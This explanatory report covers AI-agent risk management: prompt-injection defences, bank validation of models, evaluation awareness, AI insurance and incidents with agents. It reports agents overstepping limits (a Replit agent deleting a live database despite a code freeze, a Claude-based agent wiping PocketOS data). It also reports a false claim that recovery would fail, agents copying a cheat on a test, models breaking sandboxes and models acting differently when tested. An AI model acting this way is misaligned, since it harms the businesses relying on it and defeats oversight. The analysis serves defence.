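False information can also influence a choice that the plan leaves open. If the plan tells the agent to pay overdue invoices immediately, a false due date will make it pay early. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. These agents' plans have to cover many more possibilities, with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most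 57% of leading models' usual performance.

Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click might log someone in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, whereas a command called "pay" always makes a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore used cross-checks, such as comparing what the model reports seeing with the web page's code. These checks make deception harder but don't rule it out.

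Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that when a company uses several agents, they may not be safe together even if CaMeL protects each one. When one agent passes on something it has read, the words can become part of the next agent's instructions, which CaMeL treats as trusted. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their tests worked this way. They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and values, with an interpreter that keeps untrusted text out of the instruction channel. This applies the parameterised query to messages between agents. No attack then succeeded, though agents completed about three percentage points fewer of the industrial tasks than with ordinary CaMeL.

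### From research to products

Related designs have begun to reach software developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental feature called FIDES for the company's agent-building toolkit. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. Anything an agent produces inherits the strictest labels of the content it was based on. Each tool has rules for which labels it accepts, and software checks the labels against those rules before the tool runs. Unlike in CaMeL, the main model can still choose each action as it works.

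The labels can also catch honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures. Only Alex is allowed to read both emails, so the agent needs Alex's approval to send Marco a reply based on both. Microsoft wants agents to ask for approval only in cases like this. It has worked with GitHub, its software-development platform, to add experimental labels to GitHub's command-line coding assistant.

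These products have weaknesses that any security team would recognise. If a programmer forgets to label a source of data, Microsoft's toolkit treats the source as trusted and public. Once an agent has read something untrusted, the toolkit normally treats everything else in that run as untrusted too, which can block harmless work. CaMeL appears to be further from everyday use. The security company Sophos writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no version of it is ready for production.

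### The half of the cure that transfers

A parameterised query protects a database in two ways. It fixes the command before the data arrives, and it makes the database store or compare the data without interpreting it. Engineers can reproduce the first protection outside a language model, so that hidden text can't add an unplanned action, though this makes the system somewhat less useful. They can't reproduce the second, because companies use language models to interpret data, and hostile text can distort the result. A company can stop an invoice from making its agent send an email, but it still needs a source other than the model's reading of the invoice to confirm the account number.

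## Can testing before use be trusted?

A company that puts limits on a language model still has to decide whether the model is good enough for the job, usually by testing it. Banks are a useful case because they have managed the risk that their models are wrong under formal guidance since 2011. Two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued that guidance as banks came to rely on models for lending, trading and deciding how much capital to hold.

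The guidance centred on validation, an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the three parts of validation as conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

### Validating a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank builds a model that uses an applicant's income, debts and record of missed payments to estimate the percentage chance that they will default on a loan within a year.

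A validator first checks the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense for its purpose. There should be a good reason to expect each input to predict default, and the borrowers in the training data should resemble the people who will apply. This review can catch flaws before anyone measures accuracy, such as the use of doctors' antibiotic prescriptions as an input to Epic's sepsis tool.

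Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default and another 1,000 a 5% chance, the bank should see about 20 defaults in the first group and 50 in the second. Suppose it finds 23 and 80. Chance could easily explain the 3 extra defaults in the first group, but probably not the 30 in the second, so the model's estimates for riskier borrowers are too low. The bank can do much of this analysis before launch, using past loans that the model's builders set aside for testing.

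Monitoring continues these checks once the model is in use. If the bank starts advertising to self-employed people, whose incomes vary more, the model may misjudge them even though nobody has changed it.

The 2011 guidance also addressed who should check a model, since the people who build it have reasons to think well of it. It called for "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to force a change. It also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

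A credit model can still fail. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a model built on good years has no data from a recession. But the validator knows what the model is estimating and can eventually count how often it was wrong.

### Validating a language model

Now suppose the same bank wants a language model to answer customers' questions about their loans, such as what happens if they lose their job and miss a payment.

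Conceptual soundness is hard to assess because the model has no short list of inputs to review and no specification to check it against. An outside developer built the model and may not disclose its training data. The validator can still examine what the bank controls, such as the instructions and loan documents it gives the model, and consider whether a chatbot suits the task at all.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. An AI system's answer to a question about missed payments can't be checked this way. It can be accurate, incomplete and badly worded all at once, so someone has to grade it, and two experts may grade it differently. Some mistakes also go unnoticed, because a customer who is wrongly told that they don't qualify for a payment holiday may give up without complaining.

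A credit model normally gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it gets a particular question wrong 2% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing the problem. The tester would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Customers will also phrase the question in ways the tester never tried.

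Monitoring is also difficult because developers update their models often, so the bank may end up monitoring a different model from the one it validated. The bank can ask the developer to keep it on a fixed version, but developers eventually withdraw old versions.

How hard it is to validate a generative AI tool before deployment depends on its use. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* calls traditional validation "nearly impossible" for such tools, which is too strong as a general claim. If a bank used a language model to copy incomes from payslips into a form, a clerk could check a sample against the payslips and count the errors, much as the bank counts defaults to check a credit model. The article also describes fraud-detection models as hard to validate, since they adapt as fraudsters change their methods. Many of those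 are not language models, and bank regulators still expect ordinary validation to work on them.

The same article argues more convincingly that a bank may be less safe if it keeps defensive AI out of use until it passes a test designed for credit models, because criminals won't wait for the bank to finish testing.

### What US regulators changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The announcement, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the new guidance. Generative AI produces content such as text or images, and includes language models. The new guidance still covers other AI models, such as those that score loan applicants.

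The regulators also loosened the guidance for the models that remain.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules do not count |
| Generative and agentic AI | Predates generative AI | Excluded |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
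| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Models bought from others | Obtain evidence from the seller, validate independently, plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and analyse its outcomes |
| Status | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | Explicitly unenforceable; ignoring it brings no criticism in itself |

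The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against a bank of any size if poor management of its models leads it to break the law or operate unsafely.

People who hold the novel-risk view can quote the word "novel" and point out that the regulators, after fifteen years of experience with wrong models, responded to that novelty by choosing not to apply their guidance to language models and agents.

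The footnote that contains the exclusion also supports the familiar-risk view. In it, regulators tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to decide which controls to put on anything the guidance doesn't cover. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers stress that generative and agentic AI therefore remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, a later article in American Banker (2026), states the familiar-risk view in its title. Supporters of the extension view can cite the regulators' promise to ask banks for information about AI before deciding what to add.

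The footnote is weak evidence for any of them. A technology's rapid change is a reason to hold off on writing detailed guidance about it, but doesn't show that validation fails on it. The regulators were also trying to prescribe less overall, as Orrick notes, and they removed details about ordinary models in the same document. Even the old guidance covered only methods with quantitative output, so it probably wouldn't have applied to a chatbot that writes letters to customers.

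The instruction to use existing governance also does not show that such governance is enough. It specifies who is responsible at a bank but not what evidence to collect. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

### The request that has not appeared

The three regulators said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. They had not yet issued it in May, when the OCC reported that validating advanced AI was a challenge "where industry approaches are evolving", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

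It had not appeared by early December. Neither OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December, nor OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists it, although both include other documents that the OCC issued jointly with the same regulators. One is a September proposal on how banks should manage the risks of outside suppliers, which matters for language models because banks generally get them from other companies. In November the regulators extended the public comment period for that proposal.

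*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by June examiners, the officials who inspect banks, had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In September, examiners who work for individual states received their own guide, which American Banker covered in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

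The OCC (2026) gave the fullest answer so far on 4 November, in a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The OCC again calls the technology novel, but its approach is close to the extension view. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to set a separate risk tolerance for AI. A bank should instead record how AI adds to the operational, compliance and credit risks it already manages.

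The framework ranks uses of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The OCC keeps the older validation principles but lets banks change how they apply them. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system that gives varying answers, changes quickly or comes from an outside developer. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the loan chatbot, that might mean checking every answer about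 repossession and only a sample of answers about branch opening hours.

The framework offers these as suggestions and sets no new requirements. A bank can use it to predict an examiner's questions, but not to determine how many correct answers would be enough.

### When a model recognises a test

All three parts of validation assume that a model behaves in use as it did under test. This is safe to assume for a credit model. A test applicant and a real one with the same income, debts and payment record get the same score, because the model receives nothing that would distinguish them.

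A language model can receive many clues that it is being tested. A test may contain an invented company name, an unusually tidy set of files, or a password left where an agent is bound to find it. The model's training data may also include descriptions of similar tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

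Ordinary machines have also behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

The latest figures show that models often recognize when they are being tested, at least in tests that give them a chance to break rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misalignment.

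Developers have found the same tendency. They usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities, tests and risks. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

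Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 show why a good test score can be hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The score alone can't show whether the new model is much better at respecting boundaries or better at detecting that the weak sandbox is a test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, and Anthropic's comparison implies that it voiced suspicion of being tested less often. If so, a model can apparently score low without being highly suspicious, which slightly favours the first explanation, though the two models differ in other ways.

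### What a stated suspicion can prove

Testers measure how often a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. They give it scenarios and calculate the share of runs in which its reasoning or replies mention that the situation may be a test. A passing thought can therefore count as much as a firm conclusion, and the rate excludes runs in which the model recognises a test without writing so.

Interpreting a rate of 96% also requires knowing how often the model raises the same suspicion during real work. If it did so in 5% of ordinary tasks, it would be good at telling tests from real work, but if it did so in 90%, it would mostly have a habit of mentioning tests.

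An AI agent can correctly recognise a test without changing its behaviour, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already be within the limit. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, testers have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. Suppose an agent misuses a password in 3 of 100 runs when the files look artificial. If the rate is the same when the files look real, there is no sign that the cues mattered. If the rate is 12 in 100 with real-looking files, the artificial test understated the risk by a factor of four.

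Comparing the runs in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't is a weak substitute for this experiment. A clumsy scenario, such as one with an obviously fake password, may both arouse suspicion and make misuse less likely. There may also be too few runs to compare. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs remain. If it misbehaved in 3% of those, testers would expect about one case.

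Evaluation awareness affects some of a bank's tests more than others. A model that misunderstands the rules on missed payments will probably get them wrong whether or not it recognises a test, so tests of its knowledge keep most of their value. The problem is worse when the bank tests whether an agent will follow a rule it is able to break, such as a ban on opening other customers' files.

### Evidence from real use

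People who think the existing methods can cope argue that a bank can treat the test before launch as the first piece of evidence and collect the rest from the model's real work, while keeping possible losses small. This approach doesn't depend on fooling the model.

One way is staged release, as with the manufacturer's invoice agent. This finds common faults quickly but can take much longer to find rare ones. The loan chatbot could first draft answers for staff to correct and send, then answer 1% of customers directly. If the bank receives 20,000 questions a month, the chatbot would answer 200 of them, few enough for staff to read every answer. If one answer in 100 is seriously wrong, staff have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one such answer in the first month. If the rate is one in 5,000, the chance is about 4%, yet the chatbot will make about four such mistakes a month once it answers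 everyone.

Banks already do something similar when they replace an ordinary model. The 2011 guidance described parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares both the old and adjusted versions of a model with actual results. The 2026 guidance drops the detailed discussion but does not prohibit the practice.

Of the possible responses, checking models in real use has the longest history in banking, where the guidance has included outcomes analysis and monitoring from the start. The 2011 version also discussed override analysis, in which a bank studies the cases where staff overruled a model. This would suit the chatbot's first stage, because each staff correction records a mistake and its remedy. The bank could also build later tests from real customer questions, with names removed, so that the tests look more like real use. It would have to respect privacy law, and removing too much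 detail might make the questions look artificial again.

It is less clear how many banks do this for language models. American Banker describes employees who deploy a board-approved tool and then move on, as if no work remained after approval. That is one writer's impression, but a bank used to validating a model once a year could easily make this mistake with one that changes every few weeks.

The third reply is to use software outside the model to enforce limits that hold whatever the model does. Banks have long set internal limits on lending and trading, and the 2011 guidance listed checking compliance with these limits as one use of models. For AI, the OCC's framework suggests recording which data and systems an agent may reach, which actions it may take and when someone should suspend it. It distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the system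 and can step in. These are options in a guide for examiners, so they don't show that banks have applied them to agents.

Such limits don't rely on test results, so evaluation awareness can't weaken them. They work best on actions. Software can stop the chatbot from changing the terms of a loan, but can't easily stop the chatbot from misstating those terms to a customer. To catch that, the bank still has to read what the chatbot tells real customers.

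## Can losses be estimated and insured?

Testing and limits leave some risk, and a company can pay an insurer to cover part of it. Insurers lose their own money when they underestimate risk, so their decisions about AI are a useful test of whether AI losses resemble familiar ones.

### How insurers price a familiar risk

Insurers start by multiplying how often a loss happens (its frequency) by how much it costs when it does (its severity). The result is the expected loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops against fire and has recorded about 50 fires a year, with an average claim of £80,000. Each shop has about a one-in-200 chance of a fire each year, so its expected loss is about £400 a year. The insurer might charge £550, with the extra £150 covering expenses, profit and a reserve for bad years. If shops with sprinklers have had fewer fires, it can charge them less.

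This works only if future claims resemble past ones and the losses are mostly independent. A fire in a Leeds shop does not cause one in Bristol, so good and bad luck largely cancel out across 10,000 shops. An insurer that covered only the shops on one street could face claims from all of them after a single fire.

### A thousand firms and one model

Correlated failures can cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. An insurer that covers them all expects ten losses a year, or $10 million, whether or not the firms share a model.

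Sharing a model changes how far a year may stray from that average, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Take n firms, each with a probability p of a loss, and a correlation of ρ between the losses of any two firms. Counting losses rather than dollars:

`variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]`

If the losses are independent, then ρ is 0, so the bracket equals 1 and the variance is 9.9. The standard deviation is about 3.15 losses, or $3.15 million. Losses total between $4 million and $16 million in most years, and exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

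If ρ is 0.1, each firm's losses are weakly correlated with those of the 999 others. The bracket rises to 100.9, and the standard deviation rises to about $31.6 million. The average is still $10 million, but losses in bad years are much larger.

A rare fault in a model that all the firms use could produce these figures. In 99 years out of 100, about seven firms have losses, for unrelated reasons. In the remaining year, a faulty update causes losses at about 323 firms, and the insurer owes $323 million. The insurer would get little warning from past claims. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without the faulty update, and its records would then show losses of about $7 million a year, making its prices look too high.

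Insuring more firms doesn't solve the problem either. Growing from 1,000 firms to 100,000 cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 3% if losses are independent, but leaves it at about 315% if the correlation between firms' losses is 0.1.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Firms could lower the real figure by using different models, if those models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. In one set of results, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models and questions that were mostly harder to guess, they did so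 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that uses one company's leading model to check the work of another's may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

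The quiz results need similar caution. A badly worded question can lead two quite different models to the same wrong answer, and a shared error causes correlated losses only if firms use the models for similar work and fail to catch it. Newer models can also behave very differently. In Vaid's experiments, one developer's agents copied a teammate's cheat, while another's reported the faulty test. Using models from several developers probably reduces correlated failure, but an insurer shouldn't treat those models as independent.

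### Insurers that leave AI out

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "silent" exposure, meaning that an insurer may have to pay for an AI loss it never considered when it set the price. For example, if hidden text in an invoice makes the manufacturer's agent pay a fraudster, the company might claim on its crime insurance. But if that policy covers fraud only when someone deceives an employee, the insurer may refuse to pay.

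The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it benefits if companies worry about the policies they already have.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". Their definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it would include an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The narrower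 of the two main versions, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.

Other exclusions go further. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one that the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company might lose its cover if someone suing it merely alleged that AI was involved.

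More than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. By July, the Insurance Services Office was drafting exclusions for AI agents too. These filings show that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but not how often they will use that option. AIG, for instance, obtained an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it.

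CSIS also reproduces a grid that sets 14 AI risks against eight common types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A similar grid for ordinary risks would also have many gaps, because nobody expects employment insurance to pay for a stolen patent, so the total alone is weak evidence of a near-total retreat by insurers. Most of the remaining combinations pair a risk with the type of insurance that would normally cover it. Insurance for employment claims still covers discrimination by an AI hiring tool, and cyber insurance covers privacy breaches involving AI. This pattern fits the familiar-risk view better than the total does.

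### Insurers that sell AI cover

Leung and colleagues found 14 products or policy extensions that explicitly cover AI. These six, which they and CSIS describe, show how much the terms vary.

| Seller and start date | What it covers | Limit or main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, 2018 | A model performing below an agreed level of accuracy | Munich Re limits what it will pay on each performance guarantee |
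| AXA XL, 2024 | Poisoned training data, some rights infringement, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT |
| Armilla, 2025 | Underperformance, false output, regulatory violations | $25 million per customer |
| AIUC, 2025 | False output, copyright infringement and data leaks by agents | $50 million per customer, with an audit |
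| Coalition, 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Recovering stolen money may depend on a separate crime policy |
| Testudo, 2026 | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |

S&P Global reports that Testudo says it can quote a price for AI liability insurance within an hour, based on the customer's business, its model supplier and how it uses the model. This shows that at least one company is willing to price AI liability, but not that its prices are accurate.

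The limits would cover many business losses but not the largest claims against developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous year, so a customer that paid $50,000 and lost $5 million could usually recover at most 1% of that loss from OpenAI. Copyright claims are an exception, because several developers promise to protect customers against them.

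### Prices without a claims record

Insurers can exclude a risk from general policies while a separate market for it develops. They began excluding computer-related losses in the 2000s, as the cyber insurance market was developing. That market took about twenty years to mature, and much of its data came from large breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at the retailer Target and the credit agency Equifax. CSIS also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than they pushed customers to improve security. A successful insurance market is therefore weak evidence that its customers control their risks well.

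AI insurers are still near the start of this process. Leung and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, no seller of explicit AI cover had published figures on how its claims developed over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling it for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has sold it for longer, does not publish results for the product.

Lawsuit counts are a poor substitute for data on losses, because many cases may fail or settle for small sums. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* by Hill and Pocock, a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, says that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) puts the total at just over 700, which implies a starting point of only about 65. The Gallagher Re report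 also argues that courts increasingly hold the companies that use AI responsible for its failures, which matters more to those companies than the growth rate. Both Gallagher Re and Testudo have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

The available insurance doesn't match publicly reported incidents either. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products cover model drift, in which a model's performance declines as conditions change, but the study found no recorded cases of it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. However, newspapers report deepfake fraud more readily than a slow decline in accuracy, so the incident counts may understate drift.

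Severity is also hard to estimate. CSIS lists losses and claims ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misled a customer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. These losses had different causes, although CSIS attributes them all to a system confidently producing false content. The settlement concerned pirated books, and another item on the list, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud in which criminals used a deepfake. An insurer that priced chatbot errors, copyright and fraud separately would face a narrower range of losses in each category.

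Insurers also have trouble seeing how the companies they insure use AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, explains that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what it uses Claude for. A questionnaire helps until the company changes its system. All three work for CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, but their point doesn't depend on its products. A company can give an agent access to its bank account in minutes, much faster than a shop could install a new kitchen.

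Evidence from the insurance market therefore supports treating some AI losses as familiar and others as new. Leung and colleagues judge that false output and model drift meet the usual tests of insurability. The insurer Chubb likewise sees AI mainly as reshaping risks it already insures, but warns that losses may become more correlated. Leung and colleagues identify only one clearly new insurance problem, which is that many companies depend on the same few models. They found no product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when one model fails.

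Even correlated losses may not be entirely new. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an AI model, disrupted computers around the world. Insurers have also dealt with correlated losses from terrorism and nuclear accidents, where governments stepped in when private cover ran short. After IRA bombs in London in 1992 and 1993, insurers and the British government set up a shared fund, Pool Re, to keep buildings insurable.

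A similar scheme for AI would be harder to design. Nuclear power stations are in known locations, whereas one model may be part of thousands of companies' systems. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a specified event, but nobody has agreed what event should trigger payment. A model could cause much larger losses by giving subtly wrong answers for months than by being offline for a day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the AIUC study behind the 90% estimate, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

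### Estimates built from scenarios

Some people object that an AI catastrophe has no usable reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that can be used to estimate how often something happens. The fire insurer can count fires across thousands of comparable shops. Someone estimating the chance that people lose control of an advanced AI system has no past cases to count, and their estimate would depend on whether they treated it as a new technology, an industrial accident or a war.

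Touzet and colleagues concede much of this, including that methods based on long-run frequencies often don't apply. They propose building an estimate from a scenario instead. Modellers set out the steps from the source of danger to the harm, estimate the likelihood of each step, and combine these estimates, allowing for links between the steps. There may be evidence about parts of the chain even if nobody has seen all of it happen.

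Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They first used case studies and data on real attacks to estimate these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

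In a made-up example, 50 criminal groups each attack 20 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to 30 a year and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $27 million a year.

The experts are unsure of every factor, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method in full, uses three-point estimates instead of single figures. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of outcomes. If each of the four factors in the example could be half or double the best estimate, damage could range from $1.7 million to $432 million, although most results would fall well inside those extremes.

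In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk models estimated that AI available at the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained every increase, so AI seemed to help attackers with both the number and the quality of attacks. But the evidence behind these figures is thin. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and language models standing in for experts supplied the other estimates. Where the two could be compared, the language models predicted a lower total risk and were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

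That disagreement can last a long time when a catastrophe has no precedent. Touzet and colleagues recommend starting with expert judgement and updating it as evidence arrives. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10, and a company considers them equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the company should still give the more pessimistic expert about a 26% chance of being right. Developers would have replaced their models many times by then, so those ten years would be weak evidence about the next model.

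The reference-class objection is weakest for everyday losses such as those from chatbot errors, biased hiring decisions and deepfake fraud. Similar cases are accumulating, and insurers can price these losses in the usual way if they give less weight to claims from outdated systems. Scenario models are most useful for AI-assisted cyberattacks, because years of ordinary cybercrime provide a baseline. The models can help a company decide which attack to prepare for first, even if their estimates of total losses are unreliable.

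The failure of a shared model falls in between. An insurer may have no past claims, but it can ask which customers rely on which model, add up what it would owe if that model failed, and limit the total. It can do this without knowing how likely the failure is, though it would need a probability to set a fair price.

The objection is strongest for loss of control, including catastrophic misalignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a speculative risk. No scenario model can yet give a probability precise enough to set a premium. But a scenario can still show where a safeguard would stop the events leading to harm, which matters more than setting a premium when no payout could repair the damage.

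## What incidents with AI agents show

Insurers may wait years for a useful claims record, but one well-documented incident can show how an AI agent failed and what might have stopped it. Incidents can be compared on four points: the harm, its cause, which control was missing or failed, and whether a known control would have stopped it. If a known control would nearly always have worked, companies mostly need to apply the controls they already know, as the familiar-risk view holds.

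### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, a ban on changes to live systems, and the agent had instructions to do nothing without a person's approval. After the deletion, it told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data, so the lasting harm was small.

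It is unclear why the agent issued the command. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had panicked, but an agent's explanation of its behavior is just more generated text, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery. The missing control is easier to identify. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, and no barrier kept the agent's development work away from the production database, the live one the business relied on. Software teams have long separated development from production so that programmers can make mistakes safely. NDTV reproduces a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate the databases automatically. This separation would have prevented the deletion regardless of what went wrong inside the model.

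Nine months later, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access to the systems of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

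Railway already had a suitable control, but it did not cover the interface the agent used. When a customer deletes a project on its website, Railway asks for confirmation and waits 48 hours before erasing anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the agent used an older programming interface without this delay, and an access token that covered the whole account. Abdelwahab notes that agents tend to work through programming interfaces, whereas Railway had built much of its protection into its website. Railway has since extended the delay to programming interfaces. The same command also erased the backups. Keeping a copy that the agent's token could not reach, which is an old precaution, would have preserved the data.

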